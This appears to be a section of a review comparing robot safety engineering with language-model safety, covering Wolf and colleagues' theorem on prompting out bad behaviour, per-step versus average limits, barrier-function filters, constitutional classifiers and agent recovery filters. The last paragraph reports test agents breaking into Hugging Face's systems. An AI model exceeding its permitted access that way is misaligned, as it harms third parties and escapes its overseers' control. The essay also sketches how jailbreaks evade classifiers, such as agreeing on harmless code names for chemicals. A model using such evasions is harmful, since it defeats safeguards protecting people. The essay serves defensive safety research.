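### Behaviour that remains possible

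Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that making bad behaviour rare is not enough to protect a model from hostile prompts. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α × P₋ + (1 − α) × P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model receives a prompt. Each sentence gets a behaviour score between −1 and 1. The theorem makes two main assumptions about P₋. First, its average score is at most some negative number γ for every prompt. Second, its text remains distinguishable from that of P₊, in that each further sentence from P₋ adds, on average, at least β units of evidence that the text came from P₋, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

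A prompt made of such sentences shifts the model's weight towards P₋, much as evidence shifts a belief. If α is above zero, some prompt brings the model's average score below γ + ε, for any ε above zero. The number of sentences needed is at most about

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

Suppose that α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.01. The formula gives 5.3, so six sentences are enough. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only 1.4. That could count as a huge improvement under an average limit, but a hostile user would hardly notice it.

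These assumptions are strong. A language model gives every text some probability, but that does not guarantee a component P₋ that behaves badly after every prompt and remains recognisable from one sentence to the next. A model that makes occasional random mistakes may have no such component for a prompt to strengthen. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the components from a real model.

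The tests used a copy of Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model, fine-tuned to behave badly, as a stand-in for P₋. When prompted with text from this copy, the original chat model shifted towards the bad behaviour after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. This supports the mechanism, but the behaviours tested were attitudes, such as disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and detailed technical help with a weapon may not follow the same pattern.

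Wolf and colleagues also note that, under the theorem, a smaller α requires a longer prompt, so a cap on prompt length could in theory help as a defence. However, their estimate of β was about five times as high for the chat model as for the version without safety training. They conjecture that RLHF may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out with a prompt.

Liu and colleagues' equilibrium theorem, which guarantees a safe response to every prompt, is compatible with this result because the two theorems start from different assumptions. At equilibrium, the defender has no component that behaves badly after every prompt, so Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not apply. Training that stops short of equilibrium may leave such a component with a small weight, in which case Wolf and colleagues' theorem applies.

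Choosing among several responses does not remove the problem either. If a program samples n responses and returns the best-behaved one, this adds only log(n)/β sentences to the formula's result, which is 0.6 of a sentence when n is 20 and β is 5. But that program always returns one of the responses, so the theorem does not cover a safety filter that can reject all of them.

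## Which robot safety practices carry over to language models

Robotics researchers had doubts about average limits before Safe RLHF adopted one. In the hazard task, a limit of 25 steps in hazards per episode makes sense if a hazard is rough ground that wears down the wheels, but if the hazard were a person, the same limit would let the robot hit somebody in every episode.

### Stricter limits for robots

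Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of stricter methods, argue that many important constraints apply at every moment. A robot holding a glass, for example, may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. Ninety-nine correct releases do not make up for one dropped glass. The survey therefore replaces the budget for the whole episode with a limit on each step:

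cₜ ≤ w for every step t

Here cₜ is the cost of step t, and w is the maximum cost allowed for any step. Setting w to 0 in the hazard task forbids every step in a hazard. A per-response constraint on a language model has the same form, but it limits the cost of each response instead of each step.

Most methods that guarantee such limits need detailed knowledge of the robot, such as exact equations for its movements, a simulated copy, or a bound on how quickly its behaviour can change. Methods that learn the cost from experience usually have no formal guarantee. One of them, the Unrolling Safety Layer, adjusts each unsafe action until its predicted cost is low enough. It eliminated violations on several benchmarks after training, but Zhao and colleagues note that a guarantee would require perfect cost predictions.

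In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) keep the budget for the whole episode but require the robot to stay within it in every episode. If the budget is 25 steps in hazards, a robot that spends 250 in one episode and none in the next nine meets the average limit but breaks this one. They point out that a car that stays in its lane only on average could cause a catastrophe, and that a 99% chance of landing safely may not be enough for a plane. Their method makes the remaining budget part of the state, as InferenceGuard later did for text, so a robot that has used 20 of its 25 steps can start taking wider detours.

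A limit on the tail of the cost distribution is less strict than this but stricter than a limit on the average. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, developed algorithms that limit either the CVaR of an episode's total cost or the probability that this total reaches a set level. They consider the second kind of limit, which is based on value at risk, especially useful when failure is well defined, as in a collision. However, they tested the algorithms on choosing the best moment to stop a process and on recommending advertisements, so their results provide little evidence about robots.

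The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of safety. In the table, c is a robot's cost at one step, and a cost of 0 or less is safe.

| Level | What the robot must do | Formula | Language-model counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Always satisfy the constraint | c ≤ 0 at every step | Limit on every response |
| II | Satisfy it with a set probability | P(c ≤ 0) ≥ p at every step | Chance constraint |
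| I | Tend to satisfy it | for example, E[total cost] ≤ d | Safe RLHF's average limit |

An average limit belongs to the lowest level, where the method only encourages safety. Brunke and colleagues put constrained policy optimisation there too. They also found that researchers had tested much of the work on constrained Markov decision processes only on "rather naive simulated tasks". Safe RLHF thus took its limit from an area of robotics where researchers had done little testing on real machines.

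### Standards for deployed robots

The international standards for industrial robots limit each movement or contact rather than the total number of collisions, so a gentle contact does not make a harder one acceptable later. ISO 10218 limits a robot to 250 millimetres per second in the reduced-speed mode that people use to adjust it at close range. ISO/TS 15066, which covers robots that share a workspace with people, limits the force and pressure of a contact, with lower limits for the face than for the hand.

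IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, includes an average limit. It applies to safety functions, such as a circuit that cuts a robot's power when somebody enters its work area. For functions in continuous or frequent use, the third of the standard's four levels requires an average of less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. This is an expected-cost constraint in which a dangerous failure has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0. At that limit, one machine running continuously would have a dangerous failure about once in 1,100 years, and 100,000 such machines would have one about every 100 hours.

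This average is more credible than Safe RLHF's for several reasons. Engineers choose the permitted failure rate after assessing how severe the possible harm is and how often people are exposed to it. They count failures, so hours of safe operation cannot offset them. They can also calculate a machine's failure rate from those of its relays, sensors and other parts, which manufacturers test in large numbers, so they don't need to watch a whole machine for ten million hours.

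The numerical rate covers only random hardware failures. Design faults, including software bugs, are not random, because the same conditions trigger them every time. The standard controls them mainly through rules for how engineers specify, write, review and test the system.

A harmful answer from a language model is often more like a software bug than a worn relay. Once somebody finds a jailbreak, other people can use it repeatedly, so a failure rate measured on ordinary prompts may be a poor guide to later failures. Developers also have no table of failure rates for the parts of a neural network. They could still adopt the first steps of the standard by choosing a permitted rate for each severity of harm and counting failures instead of averaging scores. For the most severe harms, though, sampling alone would take too many trials to show that a model meets the permitted rate.

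### Where the comparison with robots holds

Constrained reinforcement learning for simulated robots assumes that a program can measure the hazard. This is easy in Safety Gym because the simulator records the position of every hazardous circle. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* that in a real building, a designer would have to list every harmful object in advance, and any object the designer missed could damage the robot.

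Lou and colleagues instead let a person state the rule in ordinary language. One language model condenses the rule, and another converts the condensed rule and a description of the robot's situation into lists of numbers. If the two lists are similar enough, the program assigns a cost of 1, and otherwise 0. Nobody has to write a cost function by hand, but the learned cost may be wrong, as it may be for chatbots. For a chatbot, the assumption holds only for harms that the cost model can recognise.

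Strict guarantees usually also require known dynamics, a way to predict the next state from the present state and action. A chatbot meets this condition better than any robot in one respect, because its state is the text so far and adding a token produces the next state exactly, without friction or sensor noise. But nobody can reliably predict the user's next message or what the user will do with the answer. Robot engineers often handle unknown forces by assuming a range, such as winds up to the strongest likely gust, and designing for everything within it, but there is no comparable range for what a person might type.

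A third assumption is that the harm happens during the episode. A collision happens while the robot is running, so the program can record its cost. Somebody who gets instructions for a weapon from a language model may use them weeks later or never, and the developer may not find out, so the cost of such an answer is a forecast. The assumption holds for some harms, such as an insult or a reply that makes a distressed person feel worse.

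Hostile users also look for weaknesses in the policy, unlike the hazards in the simulated task. Robotics has methods for worst-case conditions. In Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, engineers find the states from which a machine can stay safe by treating the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the worst disturbance at every moment. Brunke and colleagues cite a ten-dimensional model of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, as an example of recent progress in scaling the method. Text has far too many possible states for this calculation. Training against an automated attacker also treats the problem as a game, but it searches only some of the possible moves.

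Finally, a budget for an episode assumes that small costs add up over time. This suits wheel wear, fuel or heat, where the expense depends on the total and the owner can accept an average. In Safe RLHF, nothing accumulates from one answer to the next. Harm does add up across all the users of a service, but safe answers do not offset the harmful ones.

### Safety filters

One robot practice, the safety filter, does not require the policy itself to be safe. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any dangerous action with the most similar safe one. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones.

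Suppose that a robot is driving towards a person and must stay at least one metre away. Let h be the distance to the person minus one metre. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

If the robot approaches at speed u, h falls at that speed, so the condition becomes u ≤ αh. With α at 0.5 per second and a policy that always proposes one metre per second, the filter does the following:

| Distance to the person | h | Highest permitted speed | Speed after filtering |
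|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1.2 m | 0.2 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The robot moves freely at a distance and slows as it gets closer, so it never crosses the one-metre line. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes the general method, in which the filter chooses the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposes. The filter keeps the robot within its limits however badly the policy behaves, as long as the measurements and the model of the robot's movement are accurate and some safe action is always available.

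In one of their own experiments, Brunke and colleagues added a different kind of filter, one that predicts several steps ahead, to a poorly trained neural network balancing a simulated pole on a cart. The network violated the constraints when it ran without the filter, but the filter kept the cart and pole within them, mostly by intervening near the boundary.

For a language model, h can come from a classifier's score. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a review, describes filters that remove undesirable words during generation to keep the text below a toxicity threshold. Another approach adds one artificial token before the text and adjusts it to steer what follows. The review reports that, under mild technical assumptions, a toxicity classifier is a control barrier function for almost every possible set of model weights when this token is the control, so some adjustment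 to the token will nearly always keep the score on the safe side.

*BarrierSteer* (2026) applies the method to hidden states, the numbers that a model computes internally. It trains classifiers to recognise unsafe hidden states and uses them as barrier functions. It calculates a separate correction for the hidden state at each token, whereas simpler steering methods always push in the same direction. It also doesn't need a second language model to check the text.

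The robot in the example can move right up to the one-metre line, so a distance sensor that is wrong by 20 centimetres could let it cross. Text filters have the same weakness near a toxicity threshold. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) add a buffer that the text's trajectory through the model must not enter. They prove that the margin holds throughout generation if the text starts with enough clearance and if the classifier and the control's ability to steer the model meet certain conditions. They tested the method on a small transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

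These proofs apply to the classifier's score, which predicts harm less reliably than distance predicts a collision. A politely worded weapons recipe may get a low toxicity score. Barrier functions also work best when danger approaches gradually, leaving time to brake, but a single last word can turn a list of harmless chemicals into a dangerous recipe. By the standards of robotics, a filter that relies only on a learned prediction of danger offers little assurance. Brunke and colleagues put such filters at Level I, the same level as a limit on expected cost.

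### Filtering the training updates

A filter can also act on a model's training. In their chance-constrained method, Entesari and Fazlyab treat the model's weights as its position and each training update as its velocity. Let g be the measured violation minus the permitted amount, so that g ≤ 0 is safe. The filter requires an update d to satisfy

(slope of g) · d ≤ −κ × g

and makes the smallest change that achieves this. The dynamics are known exactly here, because the training program itself moves the weights by η × d, where η is the step size. The weak point is g, which the program can only estimate.

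The constant κ determines how early the filter starts to brake, and Entesari and Fazlyab set it to 1/η. If g changes in a nearly straight line over one step, its new value is at most

g − η × κ × g = 0

One update may therefore take the model all the way to the limit. The robot's filter would do the same if it let the robot drive straight to the one-metre line and stop there. A small error in the estimate, or curvature in g, could then take the model past the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest a buffer to reduce violations from sampling errors. A smaller κ would also restrict updates earlier, but it would slow learning near the limit.

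### Classifiers that block text

Anthropic has used a simpler filter, which blocks text instead of steering it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its researchers start with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. They use it to generate many artificial examples and train two classifiers on them. The input classifier checks prompts, and the output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. If a new kind of attack appears, the researchers can revise the list and generate new examples without retraining the language model.

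Checking an answer during generation limits how much harmful text reaches the user, although the user may keep the part that appeared before the block. Checking the answer alone can also miss harm, because its meaning may depend on earlier messages. For example, a user could agree with the model on harmless names for dangerous chemicals and then ask for instructions that use only those names.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a successor that evaluates each answer in the context of the whole conversation. A classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. The system also uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take the language model's internal activations as input.

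The new system needs 40 times less computation than the same team's version that runs a full conversation check on all traffic. In an invented example, suppose a screening check uses 1% as much computation as the full check and sends 1.5% of exchanges on to it. The average computation per exchange is then 2.5% of a full check, or one-fortieth. This approach depends on the screening check catching nearly all dangerous exchanges, because the full check never runs on those it misses.

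The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, a service with a billion queries a day would refuse 500,000 of them. Some of those refusals are presumably correct, so the rate of false refusals should be below 0.05%.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. This is strong evidence against easy universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any harmful question. It is weaker evidence about attacks that get a single question answered, which may be all a hostile user needs. The rule of three also cannot give a failure rate from these hours, because they are not independent trials.

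Another test shows the cost of filtering more clearly. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compares a language model with and without a filter called Jev that checks prompts:

| Prompts | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | 527 of 720 (73.2%) | 17 of 720 (2.4%) |
| Harmless, refused | 3 of 250 (1.2%) | 27 of 250 (10.8%) |

The filter itself blocked 24 of the 27 harmless prompts. These prompts come from XSTest and were designed to resemble dangerous requests, so ordinary users would probably see fewer false refusals. The paper does not describe the harmful prompts as attacks adapted to Jev, and a user who knew about the filter might get past it more often.

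A blocking filter avoids safety compensation because it judges each exchange separately, so a safe answer can't offset a later harmful one. It can also greatly reduce a model's failure rate. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 responses and a filter misses one harmful answer in 100, the combined rate is one in a million if the two failures are independent. But hostile users look for wording that gets past both, so the failures may often coincide. Similarly, engineers who follow IEC 61508 must account for faults that could disable two safety devices at once, instead of simply multiplying the devices' failure rates.

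### Agents that act through tools

A chatbot's filter can usually refuse a request, but an agent that is already acting may need to take a safer action instead of refusing. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of a model that stops steering a car that is speeding toward an obstacle. They define failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an empty bank account, rather than by the model's text.

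Their filter, ReGuard, starts from a margin that measures the distance from failure. For a car, this could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the price of the cart. The value of a situation is

V = max over policies of (min over time of margin)

V is the smallest margin that occurs if the agent does its best to stay safe from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. The formula uses the worst moment instead of a sum, so a long safe drive cannot offset a crash.

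A hypothetical shopping task shows why the filter must look ahead. The cart costs $80, and the agent can remove two more items to bring the total to $50 or less before checkout. If it removes the two most expensive items, at $20 and $15, the cart costs $45. If it first removes a $5 item, the lowest total it can still reach is $55. A filter that checked only the next step would allow that first removal because it makes the cart cheaper.

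Pandya and colleagues trained a Llama model with one billion parameters to estimate these values from simulated outcomes and to choose a recovery action. In their driving simulation, each system had to steer past obstacles. The controller in the first row received exact positions, while the others read a text description of the road:

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
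| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's judgement of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on outcomes clearly helped, although the GPT models had no training for this task and are no longer the strongest available. Training only approximated the perfect filter that the formula describes, and ReGuard still failed in nearly one drive in five. It recognised only 56% of the actions from which it could not recover, because it overestimated its ability to recover.

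When the researchers used the filters to protect other driving models, the filter that stopped the car had the lowest failure rate, partly because stopping ended the simulation before a crash could occur. With this filter, the car reached its goal no more often than without one. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, since the filter checked only the next action and often detected danger too late.

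The shopping test was much smaller. ReGuard and GPT-4o each kept seven of eight carts within budget, and the untrained version of ReGuard's model kept five. Eight carts each is too few to rank the systems reliably.

In another driving test, the model could only advise a simulated human driver. ReGuard's advice reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, failures fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so the test mainly measured whether it could phrase the advice persuasively. This test is closer to a chatbot's situation than the others are, because the outcome depends on what a person does with the text.

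Agents meet some assumptions of robot safety methods that chatbots do not. A program can record money spent, files deleted and messages sent, often before the task ends. A budget like Sauté's would suit spending, because the agent could see how much it had left. Under an average limit, the agent could empty one customer's account if it underspent for enough others. A limit on every step is more suitable for actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

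Researchers have also brought constrained reinforcement learning back to robots that use language models. SafeVLA (2025), which shares several authors with Safe RLHF, trains a network to turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. The network trains in simulated homes, with a Lagrange multiplier and costs for events such as collisions with fragile objects. The simulator can detect these events directly, so the cost is more reliable than a chatbot's harmfulness score. But the limit still applies to expected cost, so it permits some collisions.

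ReGuard also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks lack one. A simulator of a shopping site can show whether a cart is over budget, but an agent with internet access can affect systems that the simulator's designers did not think to include. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the evaluation organisation METR reported the following month. A filter can prevent such actions without predicting all their consequences if it allows only a short list of tools and destinations, but the agent can then do fewer useful tasks.
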